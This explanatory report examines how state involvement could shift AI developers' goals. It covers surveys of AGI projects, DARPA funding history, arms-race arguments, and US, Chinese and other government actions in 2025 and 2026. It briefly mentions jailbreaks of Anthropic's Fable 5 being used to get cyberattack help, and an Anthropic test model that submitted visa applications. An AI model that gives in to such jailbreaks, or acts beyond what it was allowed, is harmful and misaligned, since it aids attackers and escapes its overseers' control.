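# How government involvement in AI development could change the goals and incentives of the field

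## Who was building advanced AI before governments stepped in, and for what reasons?

Government involvement in AI development includes anything a state does to shape advanced AI, from funding university research to running its own laboratory. Until recently, mostly companies and university groups pursued the most ambitious forms of AI. They gave similar reasons, which were to benefit humanity, to advance knowledge and, though few said so in public, to make money. Governments have other concerns, including military power, industrial strength and national prestige. The claim under study is that the field may behave differently once states bring these concerns to it. Developers might hurry more, spend less on safety and answer to fewer outsiders. The opposite could also happen, since a government can sometimes wait when a company can't, and can make others wait too.

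### Terms, roles and motives

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a developer devotes to alignment and other ways of reducing a system's risks, instead of to raising its capability.

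AI developers race when they work faster than they otherwise would in order to beat a rival. They do this to gain a first-mover advantage, which is whatever the first developer of a technology gains over later ones. In most industries that is a head start in sales. Some writers think that in AI it could be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. Racing also produces an externality, a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. The AI risk researchers Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out that an accident with advanced AI would threaten everybody, while the benefits of being first would go to the winner. Each racer therefore has reason to accept more danger than the world as a whole would want.

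Three further terms describe the extent of a state's involvement in AI development. In a national project, a government directs or owns the development of frontier AI. Soft nationalisation is growing government control over private AI companies without full ownership. Sovereign AI refers to models and computing centres that a country controls to avoid depending on foreign suppliers.

A government can take any of five roles, and it often holds several at once:

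- A funder pays for research that others carry out. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, cite the European Commission's large-scale support for the Human Brain Project, an academic consortium with its base in Lausanne.
- A customer buys a product or a service. US defence agencies did so when they used Cyc, a long-running AI project in Texas, for work such as terrorism analysis.
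- A gatekeeper decides what others may build, sell or export, for example by demanding a licence for the export of advanced chips.
- An owner holds title to a laboratory even if someone else runs it. The US government owned Los Alamos, where physicists designed the first atomic bombs, while the University of California managed it.
- A builder employs the researchers itself, as the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state institution, does in its Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence.

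These roles carry very different amounts of control, because a funder who dislikes a project's direction can stop paying, while an owner can change it.

Governments have backed AI for military, economic and prestige reasons. In 1983 the US Department of Defense wanted, among other things, an AI assistant for Air Force pilots. The European Commission backed the Human Brain Project partly in the hope that a computer simulation of the brain could revive Europe's economy. According to an online reference entry at EPFL, the Swiss technical university, the US government saw Japan's "fifth generation" computer project, launched in the early 1980s, as a challenge to its technological dominance, much as it had seen the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957.

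### What the surveys of AGI projects found

The best record of who was trying to build AGI before states took a strong interest comes from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small US think tank whose researchers twice tried to list every active project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 projects. A 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues identified 72, with a presence in 37 countries.

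Both surveys relied on open sources, namely project websites, scholarly papers, conference proceedings and press articles. In 2020 the researchers also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had shown any visible activity in the previous three years, and classified projects by type of institution, openness of code, military connections, country, stated goals, engagement with safety, and size. Most of the increase from 45 to 72 came from the better search. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had existed then, so the field changed rather little between the two years in the columns below.

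| | Active in 2017 (70 projects) | Active in 2020 (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| At private corporations | 32 | 39 |
| At academic institutions | 21 | 15 |
| At least partly in government | 4 | 3 |
| Humanitarian goals | 33 | 38 |
| Intellectual goals | 28 | 26 |
| Profit as a stated goal | 4 | 3 |
| Known military connections | 10 | 9 |
| Dedicated work on AGI safety | 16 | 18 |

In this scheme, a humanitarian goal is to benefit humanity as a whole through AGI, for instance by curing disease or ending poverty. An intellectual goal is to build AGI as an achievement in itself or as a tool for gaining knowledge. Some projects stated both goals, and 18 stated none that the researchers could classify. Most corporate projects stated humanitarian goals (26 of 45), while most university projects stated intellectual ones (12 of 15).

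Nine projects in 2020 had military connections, counting any military funding or collaboration, even for work unrelated to AGI. Most of the nine were US academic groups with grants from military research agencies for basic science. Two Chinese projects had worked with their country's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. Only Cyc and Soar (a University of Michigan project with a spin-off company) did much applied military work, which Fitzgerald and colleagues judged to be largely tactical, improving existing forces a little. They could not establish whether 61 of the other projects had military connections.

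Of the nine military-backed projects, eight stated intellectual goals and the ninth, Cyc, stated a humanitarian one. No project in the survey stated military advantage as a goal, though earlier writers on AGI had discussed it. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their host institutions, rather than the militaries backing them, set the goals. This counts only somewhat against the idea that state involvement changes what developers aim for, because a university research group's web page is unlikely to state its sponsor's purposes.

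Governments had little direct involvement. Three projects were at least partly governmental. Two of these were entirely so, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, both part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The survey found no large government projects, which Fitzgerald and colleagues took as a sign that no state was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. They suggested that governments might matter mainly as regulators of private work, but they wrote before the government programmes of 2025 and 2026.

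### Why a shared goal might make the field safer

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of the 2017 survey, Baum described a "loose consensus" around benefiting humanity and advancing knowledge, and thought this made the prospects for cooperation on safety good. The argument is that a team has little reason to skip safety tests to win a race if it wants AGI to be good for humanity and believes its competitor wants the same. If it comes second, it loses some pride and perhaps some revenue, but still gets the outcome it cares about most.

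Fitzgerald and colleagues drew on a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which the danger rises when there are more competitors, when their abilities are closer, and when each more strongly prefers its own AGI to a rival's. Disagreement about goals tends to strengthen that preference. A government that seeks military superiority over a particular country would be an extreme case, because it wants to prevent that country from succeeding. This is the main reason to think the arrival of states could matter even if they spent no more and worked no faster than the companies.

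The surveys gave other grounds for optimism. Nearly half of the projects were based in the United States and most of the rest in allied countries, which would make it easier to agree on common rules. The projects also overlapped in people and institutions. The leader of one Australian project was on leave at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and DeepMind and OpenAI were collaborating on safety research. Chinese organisations led or joined nine projects, six of which also involved the United States.

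The consensus on humanitarian and intellectual goals may have been weaker than it appeared. Only three projects named profit as a goal, although 45 belonged to for-profit companies. Three corporate projects explicitly rejected profit, but most of the others probably cared about it. "Humanitarian" could also mean different things, since one team may have had prosperity in mind and another freedom or happiness. Good intentions had not led to much safety work either. Of the 72 projects, 18 had dedicated safety efforts, 12 acknowledged the issue without acting on it, 4 dismissed it, and 38 had no identifiable position. Purely academic projects were less likely to engage with safety than purely corporate ones, so a love of knowledge may be a weaker protection than the phrase "loose consensus" implies.

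The surveys were also limited by their reliance on open sources, where a secret military programme would not appear, and the researchers searched mainly in English. There were too many projects in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, to review one by one, so the researchers included only those whose teams said outright that they were trying to build AGI. Frontier AI then grew out of deep learning. The 2020 list includes OpenAI and DeepMind, two of its four largest projects, but leaves out Google's other main AI group, Google Brain, which the researchers classed as a maker of narrow AI. The surveys are therefore a better guide to what AGI developers said they wanted than to who would end up leading the field.

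### Military money was there from early on

Governments had also supported AI from its early years. Private money launched the field. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 towards the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, and Bell Laboratories and IBM supported the early researchers. But the US Air Force paid for nearly all of the work on the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program that many people regard as the first successful piece of AI. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Pentagon's research agency, now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), opened an office for computing research in 1962 and provided the bulk of US support for AI into the 1990s. DARPA's early funding came with few conditions. Roughly a third of the $2.3 million annual budget of Project MAC, a computing programme at the Massachusetts Institute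 of Technology, went to AI research with few specific objectives. J.C.R. Licklider, the office's first head, defended AI as a key to better military command systems, but the scientists he funded studied reasoning and language largely as they pleased.

DARPA's plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, *Strategic Computing* (1983), proposed an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" and a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups. The agency chose these applications so that their demands would drive the underlying research. It estimated that the first five years would cost about $600 million and promised gains in both national security and economic strength. The programme was also a response to Japan's computer project, so it combined security, economic and competitive motives. DARPA eventually spent just over $1 billion on it, according to *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*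 (2004), a Times Higher Education review of a book on the initiative. The reviewer noted that most people deem it a failure.

Government money, including military money, helped make AI a discipline, and for long stretches the researchers who took it kept their own aims. The claim that government involvement could change the field's goals should therefore be narrowed to a newer possibility, that a state directs frontier work and cares a great deal about which country builds advanced AI first.

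### The first statements of the worry

Writers on AI risk were considering government AGI projects well before any government showed much interest in AGI. Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, feared that nations would compete to build it for economic and military dominance. Shulman and Armstrong then described an "AI Manhattan Project", in which a state seeks a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI. Their argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design their own successors and progress speeds up sharply. A rival a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind. They added that the powers with the most optimistic or careless view of the risk would be the most likely to take the lead.

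The economist James Miller brought the idea to a wider readership in *Singularity Rising* (2012). He argued that an obedient superintelligence would be far more useful to a military than atomic weapons, since its owner could shut down every competing programme. Rival nations might therefore develop it at full speed even if they knew that haste could destroy them. Miller compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties would both do better by cooperating, but each has a reason to betray the other.

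Miller illustrated this with imagined speeches by a US president, which he later posted in the comments under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an essay by the researcher Brian Tomasik. In one, the president considers letting China and the United States inspect each other's programmes, but gives up the idea because each side could show the inspectors a fake. In another, the president has warned the Chinese premier that China's system has a 20 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. The premier probably thinks the warning is a trick, and the president admits that he would have been willing to lie. These thought experiments are not evidence of what a real president would do, but they show how hard it is for enemies to believe each other's safety warnings, even true ones. Companies with similar goals face this difficulty less sharply.

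In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) thought there was a decent chance that governments would build AGI first. He reasoned that because AI threatens national security, the military of a powerful country would not leave it in private hands indefinitely. If the US military was not already ahead in secret, it would at some point confiscate the project from a company like Google. In a later revision, he cited the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, as signs of what the US government can do when it tries. He acknowledged that governments might not take over if progress came too suddenly for officials to react, or if developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that would protect them. Companies still build the leading models in 2026, so the confiscation he expected has not happened, though he also allowed for a close partnership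 between the state and the company.

Tomasik thought a government project could go wrong because officials failed to understand the risks or because they used AI for totalitarian ends. He expected hostility between states to make both outcomes more likely. Competitors would skimp on safety to improve their odds of winning, and their judgement would suffer. They would also be readier to use AI as a weapon and less willing to build systems that took account of the other side's interests. He was less sure about Bostrom's common argument that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI, because they would not share what they learned about making it more capable either, and that would slow everyone down.

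But he also thought a race between governments could easily be better than a "Wild West" of a dozen private developers who might be unable to coordinate, and that governments that recognised the danger might be able to halt private work. One reason, given in the discussion under *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, was that two states that deal with each other repeatedly have at least a chance of a treaty. Other readers were sceptical for different reasons. One said that private companies could botch the job just as well. Another doubted that a government would ever set out to build an AI for the whole nation, let alone for the world. An existing military, intelligence or financial agency would more probably commission one for its own narrow purpose, such as building a superweapon, spying on an enemy leader or controlling the money supply.

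For some years the argument stayed mostly among specialists in AI risk, but by 2025 it had reached mainstream security research. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's centre for global affairs, debates whether the greatest risks come from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI exists, and argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to either.

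## How far have governments entered AI development by the end of 2026?

By December 2026 governments were paying for AI research, buying AI services, restricting who could use the strongest models and, in a few countries, training their own models. As far as public evidence shows, none had trained a frontier model. The US government's main role was controlling access to the strongest models, which it took on largely in June 2026. China's government steered private laboratories with money, rules and pressure. Most other states with large programmes were paying for computing centres and for domestic models that trailed the leading ones.

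### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the closest the US government has come to a national AI project. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), Trump described a race for "global technology dominance" in AI and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy, whose national laboratories trace their origins to the Manhattan Project, runs the mission.

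The task is narrower than the comparison suggests. Trump told the Energy Secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that would connect the laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data and robotic laboratories. Researchers would use it to train models for particular sciences and to create AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) that test hypotheses. The order does not call for AGI, or for a general-purpose model to compete with those of OpenAI or Anthropic. The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and semiconductors. The department was to try to show a first version of the platform working on one of them within 270 days, by 21 August 2026.

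Trump's stated motives were faster discovery, stronger national security, "energy dominance", more productive workers, a better return on taxpayers' research money and "global strategic leadership". The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) added a measurable aim, to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. The order has detailed provisions on classification, export controls and the vetting of outside users, but none on alignment or on testing how the models behave. That may be reasonable for scientific tools, but it shows that the drafters were thinking more about theft and espionage than about the models themselves.

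The order also included no budget, and most of its larger steps depend on funding from Congress. The department announced about $320 million in initial investments in December 2025. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or roughly $30 billion in today's money.

Companies are supplying much of the rest. Shortly before the order, the department announced nine supercomputers for its Argonne, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos laboratories, paid for with public and private money, according to a newsletter from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET (2025). The largest at Argonne, Solstice, is a joint design with the software company Oracle and will have 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI models. In December 2025 the department also signed cooperation agreements with 24 organisations,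 including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The US government therefore funds and builds scientific AI but gets its general-purpose models from companies.

The Pentagon also gets AI systems from companies. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI, for the stated purpose of national security. Its relationship with Anthropic later broke down over limits on military use. In the defence act for 2026, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, Congress required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026. The committee's members include the deputy defence secretary and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, but a committee of this kind only plans and advises.

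### Early access to frontier models

On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety test results to the government. His officials began to reconsider in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing office in the Commerce Department, announced that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give it access to their models before release. The accounting firm EY noted that the White House had shelved an earlier draft of a wider order because officials and companies feared it would harm innovation.

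Trump signed the final version of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Under it, the government has a classified set of tests for how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. All of this is voluntary, and under a separate clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of AI development or release.

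The stated motives are again security and leadership. Trump wrote of protecting American inventions from theft and of "our global AI dominance", and the White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), cited cybersecurity and critical infrastructure as well as keeping the United States ahead. These motives shaped the test, in which the NSA director has to judge only cyber capability. A badly aligned model that was mediocre at hacking would therefore not meet the threshold.

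### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with a more capable related model, Mythos 5. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department compelled the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The ban applied to citizens of allied countries and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

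Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the department relied on export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive goods and technology. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case in which the US had used export controls this way. Outside lawyers had little information to analyze because the government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

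Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. According to press accounts gathered in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information that could help in cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury Secretary about it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had separately made progress on its own jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) relayed a report, from a single unnamed source, that officials also suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos 5, which may have been another reason for the government's action.

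David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic answered that the flaw was narrow, that rival models shared it, and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. The company said that nobody could release a new frontier model if the government held every developer to the same standard.

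In this episode, officials demanded more caution than the developer thought necessary, which counts against the view that governments only make developers hurry. But the directive was an odd way to deal with a jailbreak, because it would have let any American, including a criminal, keep using the same flawed model. It made more sense as an attempt to keep a strategic technology away from foreigners.

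The dispute took 18 days to settle. On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026), and a spokesman said officials had been working to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic first had to agree to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

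### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While the ban was still in force, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to release its next model only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability, not a general change of policy.

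OpenAI agreed to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June it opened the model to a small group of customers whose names it had sent to officials for comment. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the flagship version, Sol, had stayed below the "critical" level for cyber risk in OpenAI's own safety rules. In tests on Firefox and Chrome, it had found the beginnings of an attack but had not produced a working one. So the government wanted a slower release than the company's rules required, as it had with Anthropic. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step that should not become the default.

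CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model publicly in July. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* called this a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release. Critics nevertheless saw the process as a form of licensing. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school's AI laboratory, had already spoken of a "backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said the country had had informal licensing without consistent rules since Mythos.

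The official was right about the law, since the June order rules out mandatory licensing. But the request would have been hard for OpenAI to refuse, because its main competitor's best models were offline at the time under a government directive.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which put the federal AI effort under one body. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (the consumer protection and competition agency); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks are also members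 (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026).

Trump said the group would make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and would protect Americans' interests, but did not say what powers it would have. Clayton, the official in charge of US policy on advanced AI, was more direct about the motive and made the first-mover argument for racing. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). National prestige may have been another motive. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that Trump had also ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change with no obvious military or industrial use.

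So far the group has mostly asked questions. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third area is broader than the cyber test in the June order. The group has 120 days to finish its work, so its deadline falls in February 2027.

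Michael is to set up a system for laboratories to report hacks, jailbreaks and other incidents early. The group's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". However, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, they discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. Their first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. For now the group relies on the powers its members already hold in their own agencies, and on a voluntary accord that AI company chiefs signed with Trump in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

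### China

China's government has gone further than the American one in planning how the country should use AI, and it has had formal gatekeeping powers for longer. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, published its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services and administration. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. These targets are for using AI, not for building AGI, and the stated motive is chiefly economic. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which the national legislature approved in March 2026, continues the initiative and pairs it with a drive for self-reliance in chips and other core technologies. Xi Jinping, China's leader, had asked for the same self-reliance at a Politburo session on AI in April 2025.

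State funds provide some of the money for AI development in China. A national AI industry fund began in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and in March 2025 the government announced a venture capital fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan for AI and other advanced technologies over 20 years. Cities invest as well. In March 2025 the model developer Zhipu raised money from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu within a few weeks. These investors usually want a company to bring jobs and offices to their city, which is a different aim from winning a race to AGI.

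Private companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot nevertheless build China's best-known models, and the state influences them mostly from outside. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, and the chatbot's output must uphold "core socialist values". These rules add political control to the military, economic and prestige motives described earlier. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they would give away secrets.

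The government's industrial aims can also slow progress at the frontier. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on chips from the Chinese company Huawei instead of the American company Nvidia. According to the report, the training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the finished model. The report relied on unnamed sources, but if it is right, the government's push for chip independence slowed the AI progress it also wanted.

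### Sovereign AI in other countries

The American export directive of June 2026 gave other governments a practical reason to want their own models. SiliconANGLE quoted the British member of parliament Tom Tugendhat complaining that British hospitals and companies had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. A spokesman for the European Commission said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. Two French politicians, Jordan Bardella and Bruno Retailleau, called the ban a wake-up call and urged Europeans to support companies such as Mistral AI in Paris. Most of the sovereign AI programmes in the table are older than the directive, but their founders had feared this kind of event.

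| | Public programme | Models produced | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Seven planned "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centres), about €30 billion including private money | None yet from the gigafactories | Technological sovereignty and competitiveness |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, a state body; computing campus planned to reach 5 gigawatts | Falcon series; K2 Think | World leadership in AI by 2031 |
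| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a company belonging to the state's Public Investment Fund | ALLaM, an Arabic model | An economy less dependent on oil |
| South Korea | About 530 billion won ($390 million) for domestic models | K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, all from companies | Models at 95 per cent or more of the level of the world's best |
| India | 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion) over five years from 2024 | Sarvam's models, the largest with 105 billion parameters | Self-reliance and wider access to AI |
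| Switzerland | Public universities and their national supercomputer, Alps | Apertus, with 8 and 70 billion parameters | An open and transparent model for public benefit |
| United Kingdom | Up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit; £225 million for the Isambard-AI supercomputer | No national general-purpose model | To be an "AI maker" and not an "AI taker" |

(Parameters are the internal numbers that a model adjusts during training, and their count is a rough measure of its size.)

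The aims in the last column are about independence, growth and national standing, and none mentions military power. Governments may leave military aims out of what they publish, but most of these programmes would be poorly designed for winning an arms race. South Korea's is the most openly competitive, although the competition is among domestic companies. The science ministry chose five teams in August 2025, gave them chips and data, and has been eliminating the weaker ones. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model, though capable, was not independent enough. It relied on a component from Alibaba's Qwen, a family of Chinese models that anyone can download.

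The Gulf states come closest to owning their AI developers. Humain belongs to a state fund, and the institute behind the Falcon models is part of the Abu Dhabi government. But they depend heavily on American companies and the US government. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first large data centre on the Abu Dhabi campus, and the campus needs US export licences to get advanced chips.

### Public money and private money

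Public spending on AI is small compared with company budgets. Early in 2026, Amazon told investors to expect about $200 billion of capital spending that year, Alphabet (Google's parent company) $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, for a total of about $500 billion. These figures include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but the companies attributed most of the increase in spending to AI. Stargate, the data centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025, planned to invest $500 billion of private money over four years.

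South Korea's budget for domestic models equals less than one day of Amazon's planned spending for 2026, and the budget for India's five-year mission equals two or three days. The EU's budget for gigafactories is much larger, but the full €30 billion, which is partly private and spread over several years, is about a sixth of what Amazon alone intended to spend in 2026. Company plans also exceed government ones in China, where Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, more than six times the size of the national AI fund.

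Solstice, the largest AI machine planned for the US energy laboratories, will have 100,000 GPUs, while xAI already had about 200,000 at one site in Memphis by the middle of 2025.

This comparison leaves out the land, electricity, tax relief, export licences and large customers that governments also provide. A regulator can also have great influence at almost no cost. The Commerce Department, for example, took two of the world's best models off the market for more than two weeks by sending a letter. Public spending is therefore a poor measure of how much control a state has, although it is a fair guide to whether the state could train a frontier model by itself.

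### States that train their own models

Several public institutions train large models. Besides Falcon and Apertus, these models include Intern-S1, a scientific model that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory released in July 2025, and a series that the state-owned operator China Telecom has trained on Chinese chips. None has matched the best company models of its time. Some also depend on companies, since the Shanghai laboratory built Intern-S1 on Alibaba's Qwen, and a university in Abu Dhabi and its partner, the technology group G42, did the same with K2 Think.

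A secret programme could exist. The 2017 and 2020 surveys of AGI projects could also have missed one, since an intelligence agency would not advertise its work. But a frontier training run now needs so many chips, so much electricity and so many scarce specialists that a government would struggle to hide one from its suppliers and the companies whose staff it hired. A secret version of a company's model, adapted for classified work, seems more plausible than a secret competitor to it.

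The US government also has less reason to build its own model while companies are willing to share theirs. Under the June order, officials can see a covered model up to 30 days before the developer's other partners do, and can help decide who those partners are. The government gets much of what it would want from owning a model without paying for training, but only as long as the companies cooperate.

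## What do governments want from AI that companies and researchers do not?

A company that builds frontier AI mainly wants to sell it. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes the prize as a significant share of the world's $100 trillion yearly economic output, which the developer would capture by automating human labour. Researchers want knowledge and the credit for finding it. Governments value revenue and discoveries too, but they also want to be stronger than particular other countries, to keep important industries at home and to be treated as leading powers. A project can serve one of these aims and fail the others, so it matters which one a government is pursuing.

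Political scientists have asked a similar question about why states want nuclear weapons. The standard view was that states build them when they face a serious military threat. In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Scott Sagan (1996) compared this "security model" with two others. In his domestic politics model, laboratories, military units and politicians push for a bomb because it brings them budgets, influence or votes, and they use foreign threats to justify it. In his norms model, leaders want a bomb because they think a modern great power ought to have one, much as small, poor countries have set up national airlines. The security and norms models correspond closely to the military and prestige motives for AI. The industrial motive has no exact counterpart, although the domestic politics model covers the people who gain from state spending on an industry.

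Sagan also warned that leaders have an interest in saying their decisions served national security, and that scholars who see a state build a nuclear bomb often work backwards until they find a threat that could explain it. Government statements about AI need the same caution, since officials tend to cite security, growth and leadership all at once. The things a government pays for and how it tests them are better evidence of its motives than its announcements.

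### Military advantage

A defence ministry judges its AI against a named rival's. A model that is excellent by commercial standards is a disappointment if the rival has a better one, while a mediocre model may be enough if the rival has none. In peacetime, commanders and intelligence analysts can only estimate how the two sides compare, and the war that would settle the question may never come.

This uncertainty pushes governments to move quickly. During the Second World War, no major power was sure that an atomic bomb was possible, but each knew that the others might be working on one, and Sagan treats that fear as the main reason for all their programmes. After Hiroshima, Stalin reportedly told his scientists to deliver atomic weapons "in the shortest possible time". In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AGI system,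 so the fear of a crippling AI attack could provoke a war even if such an attack was technically impossible. Defence ministries want secrecy because published methods would help the enemy, but secrecy adds to the problem by leaving the enemy uncertain and inclined to assume the worst.

A military sponsor with these concerns would pay for cyber operations, intelligence analysis and driverless vehicles. It has less reason to pay for tutoring software, or for research whose value depends on open publication. DARPA's loosely supervised early grants show that some military sponsors are more patient.

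Armed forces also have a strong reason to move slowly, because their own people suffer when equipment fails. A company can fix a faulty chatbot a week after releasing it, but a pilot whose software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a hostile one may have no chance to correct the error, and in combat an enemy will be trying to cause it. According to senior officials, for example, the scientists in South Africa's atomic programme did not consult the military about the design, and their first device was too big for an aircraft to deliver. Armscor, the military's engineering organisation, took over the programme in 1978, and the device had to be redesigned because it did not meet Armscor's safety and reliability standards.

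The difficulty is greater for the most ambitious uses of AI. James Fearon, also writing for Perry World House, doubts that AGI would allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test the attack under real conditions. A general would have to stake the country's survival on an untried system. Military sponsors may therefore hurry to build a system and then hesitate to use it. But their caution is mostly about whether the system works for its owner, and a reliable weapon can still be very dangerous to everyone else.

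### Industrial strength

An industry ministry wants jobs, exports, wide use of AI and less dependence on foreign suppliers. Officials, customers and eventually voters judge its performance, and the results take years to appear because businesses have to retrain staff and reorganise work.

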